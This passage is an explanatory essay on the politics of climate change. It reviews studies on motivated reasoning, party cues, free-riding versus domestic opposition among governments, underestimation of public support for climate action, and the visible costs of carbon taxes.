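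Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, ran an experiment to distinguish between these accounts. They recorded what participants already believed about climate change, then asked them to judge arguments on both sides. Some had to answer quickly or while remembering something else, which left them less capacity to reason. If people use reasoning to defend their party, participants without these constraints should have been more partisan. Instead, reasoning more brought people's judgements closer to their own earlier beliefs, and it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. This favours Druckman and McGrath's account, although the earlier beliefs could have come from years of motivated reasoning, which a short experiment would not detect.

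People also accept some facts that we might expect them to resist. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants raised their estimates of how many scientists agree, and became slightly more convinced and more worried. But the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

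### A test with $20 at stake

*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether Americans deceive themselves about climate change when given a reason to. About 800 people chose between keeping $20 and giving it to a climate charity, and the researchers carried out the choices of a random tenth of participants. A comparison group of the same size could only choose between two climate charities, so its members had no selfish choice to justify. Both groups then estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of recent warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy.

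If people excuse selfishness by doubting the science, the group that could keep the money should have guessed higher. Its average guess was 33, compared with 36 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, any exaggeration would be less than one scientist in 100. In similar tests, the rest of the 4,000 participants chose between two videos, one of which played down climate change. About half chose that video, whether or not they had been able to keep the money. People who knew in advance that they could watch it were not reliably more likely to take the $20.

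The money was a real temptation, since more than 40% of those who could take it did. The measures also detected political differences, with 60% of Republicans in the comparison group choosing the slanted video, against 39% of Democrats. But Stoetzer and Zimmermann tested only whether people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour. They point out that loyalty to a political group, which their experiment did not vary, could still be a strong motive for denial.

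Even when they were paid for accurate guesses, Americans thought that about a third of climate scientists doubted that humans cause warming, when almost none do. Some of what looks like denial is therefore probably the simpler problem of misinformation, part of which companies spread deliberately.

### Following party leaders

Most people have no time to study climate science, so they rely on politicians and commentators they trust. In the late 1990s, American Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The evidence for warming had grown stronger in the meantime, but the parties' leaders had come to disagree more about climate change.

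Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) showed Americans the same climate policies under different sponsors. Democrats and Republicans both liked a policy more when their own party sponsored it. People may also react against the other side's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that news coverage carried far more messages about climate change from Democratic than from Republican politicians, and concluded that Republican voters became more sceptical largely in response to the Democrats.

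This evidence suggests that psychology alone doesn't create the division, though it doesn't settle whether voters are protecting their standing in a group or trusting their own side. Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding (2018) compared 25 countries and found that conservatives in the United States were more sceptical about climate change than the pattern elsewhere would suggest. In most of the other countries, ideology was only weakly linked to scepticism. Conservatives everywhere have friends to please and may dislike regulation, so the American split needs a cause that is stronger in America. The behaviour of its party leaders is a good candidate.

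### What persuasion achieved in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether psychological techniques can change people's response to climate change. The researchers asked experts for promising techniques, chose 11 and tried them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious number-checking task in which each completed page paid for a real tree.

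| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer in time and place | +2.3% |
| Support for policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None of the 11 | No increase |

Several of the approaches reduced tree planting, perhaps because participants had already spent time reading or writing. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the small gains occurred mostly among people who were not sceptics. Belief and policy support were already high, which limited how far they could rise. The tree-planting result is more discouraging, because participants mostly accepted the problem and were asked for a few minutes of dull work.

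The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a newer trial, which tested 17 approaches chosen from about 60 proposals. The most consistently effective one told people that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make them feel good and connected. This message and one about protecting the purity of the land persuaded Republicans to take financial steps, such as donating or committing to divest. Their resistance can evidently change, and a hopeful message may reduce the kind of helplessness Norgaard saw in Norway. But people who choose to donate once may still oppose a carbon tax, which they would have to pay every month whether or not they felt inspired.

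Telling people about their own emissions seems to do less. The oil company BP first promoted the personal carbon footprint calculator, and environmental agencies still recommend such tools. In an American trial reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), feedback on personal emissions did not change behaviour.

### Slow policy without denial

The 54-point gap between American Democrats and Republicans on the cause of warming probably comes partly from motivated reasoning and partly from differences in whom they trust. The gap matters outside the United States because the country is a major emitter and has repeatedly left or weakened climate agreements.

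Motivated reasoning explains much less about countries where few people deny the problem, such as Germany, which pressed for weaker limits on car emissions, and Japan, which has a very low carbon tax. Even if every remaining sceptic in these countries changed their mind, governments would still face the same pressure from car makers and steel companies, and the same concerns about fuel bills.

Norgaard's kind of avoidance could still operate there. But to count it as a separate cause, researchers would have to show that people who avoid the subject would otherwise demand action. Many may rank jobs and prices higher, or think their own efforts would make no difference.

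### Officials and executives

Motivated reasoning could do more damage among a few thousand decision-makers than among millions of voters. A minister's mistaken belief can affect policy, while the harm still falls mostly on other people. Decision-makers also have more to gain personally from believing what their party or employer believes, since their careers may depend on it. Flörchinger, Perino and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impact of Information Provision on Revealed-Preference Support for Climate Policies* that politicians may choose less effective measures either because their own beliefs are motivated or because they cater to voters whose beliefs are. Their experiment, however, tested members of the German public, not politicians.

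The best direct evidence about politicians concerns public services rather than climate. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish politicians figures on how well public services performed. The politicians often misread figures that contradicted their existing views, and those views influenced their answers even more when they were given more evidence. If politicians treat climate evidence the same way, another scientific report may do little to persuade those who already oppose action.

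The record rarely shows what executives privately believed. When ExxonMobil's chief executive dismissed the kind of projections his own scientists had made, he may have been lying, or he may have persuaded himself that they were wrong. We can infer little from the $20 experiment about someone whose whole career depends on oil.

The EPA's switch from scientific to legal arguments for repealing US climate rules is just as hard to interpret. Officials who had talked themselves into doubting the science might make that switch, but so might officials who never doubted it and wanted the rules repealed for other reasons.

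## Do governments wait for one another?

Free-riding and domestic conflict both lead to too little climate policy, so we can't tell from the shortfall alone which matters more. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger looked instead at how governments respond to one another. If each government holds back because others might not act, it should do more when others do more and less when others drop out. If domestic conflict decides policy, a government should change course when the balance of power at home shifts, whatever happens abroad.

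Whether governments are waiting for one another affects where to put the effort. If they are, they need a treaty with monitoring and penalties. If they aren't, even a perfect treaty would leave them facing the same opposition from carmakers, utilities and unions.

### What happened after the United States left Kyoto

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, drew two predictions from the free-riding view: governments would match one another's efforts, and they would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. They tested these against policy data, archives and interviews with people close to the decisions. They concluded that governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without such a treaty.

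Strong evidence that governments don't wait for one another comes from 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, partly because it set no limits for China and India. The United States was then the world's largest emitter, so every other government had an excuse to stop. Climate policies kept spreading anyway. The EU and Japan ratified the treaty the following year, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005.

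The American exit did weaken the treaty. Kyoto could take effect only if countries with 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Once the United States left, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia. Negotiators let Russia, Japan and Canada count more of the carbon that their forests absorbed, which made their targets easier to meet. Canada still left in 2011, and its environment minister complained that the treaty did not cover the United States or China. But the government may also have had reasons to leave that did not depend on other countries. The prime minister, Stephen Harper, came from the oil province of Alberta and had called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" in 2002.

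Aklin and Mildenberger take a similar view of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which the Senate passed 95–0 in 1997. The archives suggest that people who already opposed climate policy used "others must act first" as an argument, though people often cite the vote as proof that Americans would not act before China and India did. Later events fit this reading, since Republican leaders also opposed the Paris Agreement, under which China and India both made pledges. But China's pledge allowed its emissions to rise until about 2030, so a senator who sincerely wanted equal sacrifice could still have objected.

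### What voters want if other countries do nothing

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found that most voters don't insist that their governments wait for others to act. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79% said their side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less. The lowest figure was 61%, in Turkey. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did.

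In American surveys between 2002 and 2013 that named China and India, about 80% of those with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Just 9% took the Byrd-Hagel position that it should act only if both rich and developing countries did.

People may tell a pollster that their country should do as much as it can because they expect action to cost them nothing. Tingley and Tomz checked for this in the World Bank poll and found that people who expected energy prices to rise were at least as likely to want unconditional action as those who did not. This is reassuring, but it shows only what people said before they had to pay for any action.

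Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults, more than half of them Democrats, what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries kept their use steady, 64 if they cut it a little and over 70 if they cut it a lot. The average did not fall if other countries increased their use. About as many people wanted the United States to make up for the extra pollution as wanted it to increase its own use.

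So these Americans would follow other countries' good examples but not their bad ones. This is a problem for cooperation through repeated play, which depends on the threat to stop cooperating if others cheat. Voters were more willing to punish polluting countries in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if those countries had broken a treaty. Nordhaus's climate club would rely on that kind of penalty.

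Governments often promise to do more if others do, hoping to persuade them to act. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested such promises with three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Unconditional promises made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious policies at home, while conditional promises did not. This is evidence against using conditional pledges to bargain, but it also shows that voters pay some attention to what other countries do.

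A Swiss study points the other way. *Climate Change Policy Preferences and Foreign State Behavior* describes survey experiments with 3,464 people, some of whom learned that major emitters were missing their targets. Learning this sharply reduced support for tougher Swiss targets, and even for meeting the existing ones. The drop was particularly large among people who already disliked climate policy or thought it would cost them a lot, as we would expect if it is mainly opponents who argue that "others must act first". But support also fell in other groups. Perhaps people resent a country that breaks its promise more than one that burns more oil, which would help explain why the Swiss and American results differ.

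### A free-rider has no need to wait

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models of free-riding predict neither reciprocity nor inaction without a treaty. If they are right, much of the evidence above does not bear on whether countries free-ride, because it shows only that both are absent.

The ten-country example, in which a tonne of emissions does $10 of damage in each country, shows why. Suppose each country can make three one-tonne cuts, costing $5, $8 and $40. It will make the first two, because each prevents $10 of damage to it, but not the third. The other nine countries' decisions don't change the costs or benefits of these cuts, so it will make the same choice whatever they do.

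A government can act without a treaty, ignore its neighbours and still free-ride. For example, it might skip an emissions cut that would cost it $40 and save the world $100, because $90 of the benefit would go abroad.

Other versions of the theory give other answers:

| Theory | Assumption | If other countries cut more, a government will |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Every tonne does the same damage | Do what it was doing anyway |
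| Free-riding | Each extra tonne cut prevents less damage than the last | Do less |
| Free-riding | Governments punish cheats by cutting less themselves | Do more |
| Domestic conflict | The balance of power at home decides | Do what it was doing anyway |

Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence therefore counts mainly against the version of the free-riding explanation in which threats of punishment sustain cooperation. It doesn't distinguish domestic conflict from the simplest kind of free-riding, because both predict the same response.

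Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that the evidence for free-riding was still missing. They had argued in 2020 that even the subtler versions of the theory could not be distinguished from domestic conflict using the available data. They have a point, because if free-riding is compatible with governments doing more, less or the same, none of those responses supports it. Kennard and Schnakenberg showed that the test could not refute free-riding, but they did not show that free-riding explains the delay.

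Both explanations could be true. A government might count only the $10 of damage at home and skip even the $8 cut because a coal company objected.

### Do countries do only what pays at home?

We can learn more from how much each country does than from whether it reacts to others. Sweden has about half a per cent of the world economy, so in Nordhaus's model it would charge about half a per cent of the social cost of carbon if it considered only itself. Even at the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190, that is about $1 a tonne. Sweden charges well over $100 a tonne on most petrol, diesel and heating fuel. The tax also raises revenue, and for many years Sweden charged much of its industry less, but a gap this large suggests Swedish governments gave some weight to people elsewhere.

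The pledges before the Paris conference look more like free-riding. In an example from Chen and Zeckhauser, a country with four times the population of an otherwise identical one contributes sixteen times as much when each acts in its own interest. The actual pledges were less lopsided, but larger economies still tended to promise larger cuts per dollar of income, with a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. Countries more exposed to climate damage did not promise more, and by some measures of exposure they promised less. A free-riding model can explain this too, since a small country like the Maldives would barely slow sea-level rise by ending its own emissions.

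However, the countries that had emitted most since 1970 also promised disproportionately large cuts, and this link was much stronger (a correlation of 0.73). Chen and Zeckhauser suggest that a feeling of responsibility may explain it, a motive that simple free-riding doesn't allow for. The result also fits poorly with the domestic-conflict view, because heavy emitters tend to have powerful fossil fuel industries. Both results depend on comparing each pledge with a forecast of what the country would have emitted without it. A country whose emissions were about to level off could look generous by promising a cut that required little effort.

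### Learning from one another

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examined climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. Countries passed more laws in the years after a burst of lawmaking elsewhere, even after adjusting for each country's own trend. If governments did less when others did more, they should have passed fewer laws in those years.

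In Melnick's model, no government knows whether a move to clean energy will pay off economically. When one government adopts an ambitious policy, it reveals that it expects a good return, which makes a second government more optimistic. But the second government also has less to gain from its own emissions cuts, because the first has already made some, so it is tempted to free-ride. It follows the first if its optimism outweighs the risk of investing in a policy that might fail.

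He then treated American presidential elections as sudden changes in what other countries could expect from the United States. After Joe Biden won in 2020, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. After Donald Trump won in 2016, it fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance. If governments were free-riding, doing less when they expected others to do more, they should have done less after Biden's victory and more after Trump's.

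The 2020 result is hard to attribute to the election alone, because the estimate draws on about four years either side of it, a period that included the pandemic and the recovery spending that followed. Melnick got similar results when he allowed for trends over time, but a trend may not capture a shock that hit nearly every country at once. His data also include laws on research and adaptation, which may not cut emissions.

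### The second US withdrawal from Paris

Trump provided another test when he ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later. His first withdrawal lasted only a few months before Biden reversed it, so other governments had more reason this time to expect a long absence.

Other governments kept making promises. In September 2025 China promised its first absolute cut, of 7–10% below its peak emissions by 2035. The EU followed in November with a pledge to cut emissions by 66–72% from their 1990 level by the same year. But the EU has agreed to postpone a carbon price on heating and road fuels until 2028. Nobody knows what these governments would have promised if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

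Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, calculated that the rest of the world had pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for each tonne that the United States had pledged. They take this as a sign that US policy may prompt pledges elsewhere. The ratio alone can't show that, because the United States produces little more than a tenth of global emissions, so other countries would pledge several tonnes for each American one even if they ignored US policy. If they now keep their pledges without the United States, American pledges probably didn't prompt theirs. Emissions data from around 2030 will be better evidence of whether they do than government statements are now.

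### The collapse of the talks in Antalya

COP31, the 2026 round of the annual UN climate talks, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November, two days late and without an overall agreement. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), the talks had last ended without one in 2009. Governments did reach narrower decisions, including on finance and adaptation.

Accounts disagree about who caused the failure. European Parliament Research blames Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, which blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the EU, Britain and many small islands, then refused a text that did not mention fossil fuels.

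Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the pact's collapse in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They dispute that 130 countries backed the EU's demand for a "roadmap" to that transition, and count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not back it. Their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources.

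Countries at the talks also disagreed about money. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) reports that the African Group and much of the developing world blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change* (Kurmelovs, 2026) reports that several developing countries called the EU hypocritical for demanding an end to fossil fuels while refusing to provide finance.

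The two disputes support different theories. The exporters' veto, like Saudi Arabia's earlier efforts to undermine the IPCC, looks like owners defending the value of their assets. The quarrel over finance is closer to free-riding, since everyone would benefit from cleaner energy in poor countries but each government would prefer another to pay for it. But these talks require consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most would accept. We can therefore infer little from the collapse about what the other governments were willing to do.

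Governments' actions at home after a failed summit are more informative. In the six years after the 2009 Copenhagen talks broke down, Mexico passed a climate law, and South Korea and several Chinese cities and provinces opened carbon markets. Nine days after the Antalya conference, EU negotiators agreed to extend their carbon border charge, although work on the extension had begun well before the conference.

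### Evidence that would settle the question

An enforceable deal would be the cleanest test of whether free-riding or domestic industry holds governments back. In the ten-country example, a free-riding government would sign a treaty binding all ten to make the $40 cut, because it would come out $60 ahead. A government controlled by a coal company would still refuse. No one has yet offered countries such a deal on climate, though the EU's border charge comes closest. If countries that export to Europe respond by pricing carbon, researchers would still need to find out whether ministers or exporters pushed for it.

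Governments' internal records would also help settle the question. For the free-riding view to hold, there must be cases in which ministers wanted a policy, had the votes to pass it and dropped it because other countries were not acting. If the records mostly show ministers giving that reason in public after losing to an industry in private, Aklin and Mildenberger are right. Their work on the Byrd-Hagel resolution covers only one vote in one country, and the records that matter most now are in Beijing and Delhi, where outsiders are unlikely to see them soon.

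Elections are easier to study. Melnick had only two, both in the United States. Researchers could look at close elections in several large emitters and, instead of counting laws, measure what other governments did about carbon prices and coal plants in the following months.

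## Do people know how many others want action?

Most people want their government to do more about climate change, but they may not realise how many others want the same. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most people hold a view but most wrongly think few others do. This mistake could keep voters quiet even if they didn't care what other countries were doing.

Suppose 70 of the 100 adults in a village would come to a meeting in favour of a wind farm, but only if they expected at least 50 people to be there. If each of them guesses that 40 will come, all 70 stay at home, and the empty hall seems to confirm that support is low. These villagers are conditional cooperators, who would come if they knew the true number, whereas free-riders would still stay at home. People who think they are outnumbered also tend to avoid the subject, so their friends hear less support than there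 is and become quieter themselves. If this is what holds climate policy back, accurate opinion polls could achieve a good deal without any treaty or tariff.

### The survey of 125 countries

The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added four questions to Gallup's world poll in 2021 and 2022. Gallup interviewed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, usually about 1,000 in each. The economists discussed the results with Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*.

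Interviewers first asked whether people would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, 6% would give a smaller amount and 26% would give nothing. The share willing to give 1% ranged from 30% to 93% across countries and was above half in 114 of them. It was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62%) than in the poorest fifth (78%). In two other questions that did not mention a cost, 86% said people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89% said their government should do more.

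Interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would give the 1%. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points too low. The average was too low in every country, and in 110 of the 125, most people thought fewer than half would contribute.

The economists had tested the income question on about 2,000 Americans, who also divided money between themselves and a climate charity, knowing their choice might be carried out. Those who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they would not. So the answer helps identify more generous people, but it doesn't show that 69% of people worldwide would actually give 1% of their income.

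People who thought more of their compatriots were willing to contribute were also more likely to be willing themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point higher chance of saying yes. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting a 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may assume that others are like them, which would produce the same pattern even if their guesses had no effect on their willingness.

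### Americans' guesses about particular policies

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, found similar errors about specific policies. They asked 6,119 Americans to guess national support for policies. Another team had polled the public on the same policies that year, using the same wording.

| Policy | Actual support | Average guess |
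|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Green New Deal, a package of clean-energy investment and job creation | 66% | 38% |

Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but Democrats' guesses were also far too low. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country.

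People may underestimate support for climate policy because they judge the country by their friends. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* It would explain why opponents underestimate support, if they mostly know other opponents. But supporters who mostly know other supporters should overestimate it, and in reality they underestimate it too. The model can reproduce the real pattern if opponents are also unusually prominent, for example in the media, but the evidence for this is mixed. An earlier study of American television found some channels strongly in favour of climate policy and others strongly against, with no clear bias overall.

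### What politicians and their staff believe

Politicians' mistakes about public opinion could affect laws more directly than the public's own mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior advisers to members of the US Congress what share of people in their state or district supported limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Actual support ranged from 50% to 82% across districts, but 78% of the advisers guessed too low. Nearly three-quarters of them missed by more than seven points, roughly the margin of error in the district figures.

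Advisers who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups tended to be less accurate about what constituents wanted. In an experiment, advisers were also more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents' views if it came from businesses than if it came from ordinary residents. So an industry may be able to win over a politician partly by giving a false impression of what voters want. Advisers' own opinions mattered too: every Democratic adviser underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it.

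Only 101 advisers took part, fewer than one in ten of those invited, and the researchers did not measure whether the errors changed any votes in Congress. But politicians elsewhere make similar mistakes. In Britain in 2024, according to the climate news site Drilled, 72% of the public supported building onshore wind farms in their area, but only 19% of members of parliament thought that most of their constituents did. The University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* describes a survey at the UN Environment Assembly. Respondents estimated that 37% of the world's population would give 1% of their income, but the 125-country survey had found 69%. The respondents, who included at least 24 active negotiators according to the Oxford Smith School, were about as wrong as the general public.

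Politicians with accurate polls might still do little, because few people choose whom to vote for based on climate. Drilled also reports on Britain's Reform UK, which has called climate concern "hysteria". Among those who voted for it in 2024, 62% said it was important that the government cared about tackling climate change. But 72% gave its stance on immigration as a reason for their vote, and only 4% gave its environmental policies. A politician who ignores these voters' views on climate probably loses very little support.

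### What happens when people learn the true figures

People who learn how many others want action might speak more freely, expect their own efforts to achieve more, or treat other people's concern as evidence that the problem is serious. Four teams have tested for these effects.

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, told some American participants that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and others that 79% think people should. They then asked all participants to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a few, picked at random. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and told half of them how many people in their country believe that humans are at least partly causing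 climate change.

In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues showed half of 2,801 Germans the results of real polls on climate policy, and questioned most of the sample again two weeks later. Kevin Tiede and colleagues told some Germans and Americans that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to donate. Milligan (2026) reports their results in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*.

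| Outcome | Effect of learning the true figures |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about other people | Up 10.8 points immediately in a follow-up in Brazil (Geiger and colleagues); up 2–3 points on most questions after two weeks in Germany (Barnfield and colleagues) |
| Belief in human-caused warming | No change (Barnfield and colleagues) |
| Willingness to speak about climate change | Up by 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance (Geiger and colleagues) |
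| Support for policy | Up in the United States (Andre and colleagues); no change in Germany (Barnfield and colleagues) or in the priority people wanted governments to give climate change in 11 countries (Geiger and colleagues) |
| Donations | Up $12 or $16, about 5–6% (Andre and colleagues); no obvious change (Milligan) |

People evidently take in the information, but it rarely changes much else. Vlasceanu and colleagues also tried correcting pluralistic ignorance, as one of 11 techniques tested in 63 countries, and Drilled reports that it had no effect on people's views about climate change. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports that the correction slightly raised policy support in countries that tolerate breaches of social norms, but not in stricter ones. That difference was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of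 tests they had run.

The American result is the main exception. The effects there were strongest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous, the group campaigners usually find hardest to persuade. People may also be more generous with $450 from a researcher than with their own income.

The two results on donations are compatible, because Tiede's result rules out a large effect but not one as small as Andre and colleagues found. In another of Tiede's surveys, only 4% of people donated. If the information raised that share by 6%, to about 4.25%, an experiment would need almost 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the rise.

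The German result on policy support is harder to dismiss, because the information failed to change views even among the people who had guessed lowest. Most Germans had little to correct, since on average they did not underestimate support much. The information did make people slightly more likely to think parliament would pass drastic climate measures, but this effect disappeared within two weeks.

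Donations also matter less for climate policy than votes, protests and letters to politicians. The closest evidence on political action is the tiny effect on willingness to speak. That effect might grow if each person who speaks encourages others, but a survey that takes a few minutes cannot show whether it does.

### Do guesses simply drift towards half?

People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess something near the middle, whatever the subject, so they underestimate large groups and overestimate small ones. Tiede and colleagues found that people underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated support for unpopular ones. According to the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede thinks this general habit could account for part of what researchers call pluralistic ignorance.

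We can estimate how large that part is from a formula that Landgren and colleagues use. Written in terms of odds, it is:

perceived odds = (expected odds)^(1 − *γ*) × (observed odds)^*γ*

The expected odds are what a person assumed beforehand, and *γ* (gamma) is the weight they give to what they observe, from 0 to 1. If 69% of people are willing to contribute, the odds are about 2.2 to 1. Someone who expected an even split and gives the expected and observed odds equal weight (*γ* = 0.5) will perceive odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. That explains 9 points of the 26-point gap.

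A general habit of guessing close to 50% can explain at most part of why people underestimate support. Someone who ignored everything they had observed and guessed 50% would be only 19 points too low, but the average guess was 43%, and Americans' guess for the carbon tax was 37%. Something else must make people think that supporters are a minority. The habit could still account for much of the gap, and it would explain why correcting people has so little effect, since someone who guessed low only because they had never thought about the number wasn't staying quiet because of it.

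### Saying yes is easier than paying

In Tiede's first survey, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to WWF, and 4% did so when they had the chance. They guessed that 34% of the others would say yes and that 23% would donate. Their guess about what others would say was nearly right, but they greatly overestimated how many would donate. A conditional cooperator presumably cares more about what others do than what they say, and the 4% donation rate is discouraging.

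The test was harsh because people had to decide on the spot whether to give to a charity they had not chosen. Tiede told Milligan that more people might donate with more time and a choice of charity. Someone can also refuse to donate alone but accept a tax that everyone has to pay. The question in the 125-country survey did not specify whether others would have to contribute.

Support for action in general is also higher than support for particular measures. The economists who ran the 125-country survey told Evans that the two cannot be equated. In German polls, measured support depends heavily on the wording. In one, 73% called a tax on aviation fuel a rather good idea, but only 60% of a comparable group in Barnfield and colleagues' survey agreed that the government should impose one. Just 41% wanted a carbon tax on all goods and services, and 28% wanted to ban sales of new petrol and diesel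 cars by 2030. Neither of these two measures had majority support, and Germans on average overestimated support for both. Publishing the true figures could therefore discourage supporters.

### Compatriots and other countries

Most voters don't want their government to wait for other countries, which is compatible with conditional cooperation because such cooperation is a matter of degree. Many people lean towards contributing anyway, and become more willing if they expect others to contribute. In the 125-country survey, the relationship between people's own willingness and their guesses about how many compatriots would contribute implies that someone who expected none to do so would still have had roughly an even chance of saying they would contribute.

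The two kinds of survey also cover different decisions. In the 125-country survey, people answered questions about their own money and their compatriots' behaviour. Someone who pays voluntarily may resent a neighbour who doesn't. A national policy makes the neighbour pay too, which removes much of the reason to hold back, even if people in other countries pay nothing.

Foreigners' views can still have some influence. Barnfield and colleagues cite an experiment by Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. This fits the evidence that voters respond to good examples abroad without requiring them.

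### A trial that could settle the matter

The existing experiments mostly tell people once how many others want action, then ask what they think. A better trial would repeat the message for months and measure how people vote. Vlasceanu told Milligan that people may need to hear such a message many times, or see for themselves that others support action.

Switzerland would be a good place to try this, because it holds referendums on climate measures and publishes the results for each municipality. Before a vote on a heating-fuel levy, for example, researchers could ask residents of several hundred municipalities whether they supported the levy and how many of their neighbours they thought did. They would keep the municipalities where most people supported it and most underestimated that support. In a random half of these, people whom residents trusted would repeatedly give them the local figures.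 The researchers would then compare turnout and votes between the two halves, and poll residents again to check that their estimates of local support had risen and stayed higher.

A second trial could test politicians. Researchers would send a random half of a parliament's members accurate polls of their constituents' views on a pending bill, then compare how the two halves voted. Party discipline would hide any effect in many parliaments, so the trial would need a free vote or a legislature where members often vote against their party.

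If residents' guesses rose by 15 points and stayed there but the referendum results did not change, pluralistic ignorance could not be an important obstacle to that levy. If their guesses barely rose, the trial would show only that the campaign had failed to inform them.

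## Does support survive visible costs?

Voters who know that most of their neighbours want climate action may still turn against it when they see the price. Most people say they would give up some income to fight global warming. But since 2014, Australia and Canada have scrapped carbon charges and France has frozen one, after protests or opposition campaigns. Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991, so a visible cost doesn't always destroy support.

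### Why a carbon tax is an easy target

A carbon tax can be less popular than a rule that costs people more, because the tax's cost is easier to see. Drivers notice the tax whenever they fill the tank, while the benefit of a safer climate comes decades later and goes to everyone. A rule that makes carmakers build cleaner cars also costs buyers money, but few of them can tell how much of a car's price comes from the rule.

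Economists often propose returning the revenue from a carbon tax to the public. In 2019 more than 3,300 American economists signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax that returns the revenue in equal payments. Suppose five adults emit 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pay €50 a tonne. The tax raises €750, so each gets €150 back. Two gain €100, two gain €50 and the heaviest emitter loses €300. Most people gain because a few heavy users, who tend to be richer, pay much of the tax. Everyone still has a reason to emit less, because each tonne they cut lowers their tax by €50 and everyone gets the same payment however much they emit.

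The difficulty is that people see the tax every week and the payment perhaps once a year, on a form they may not read.

### France and the yellow vests

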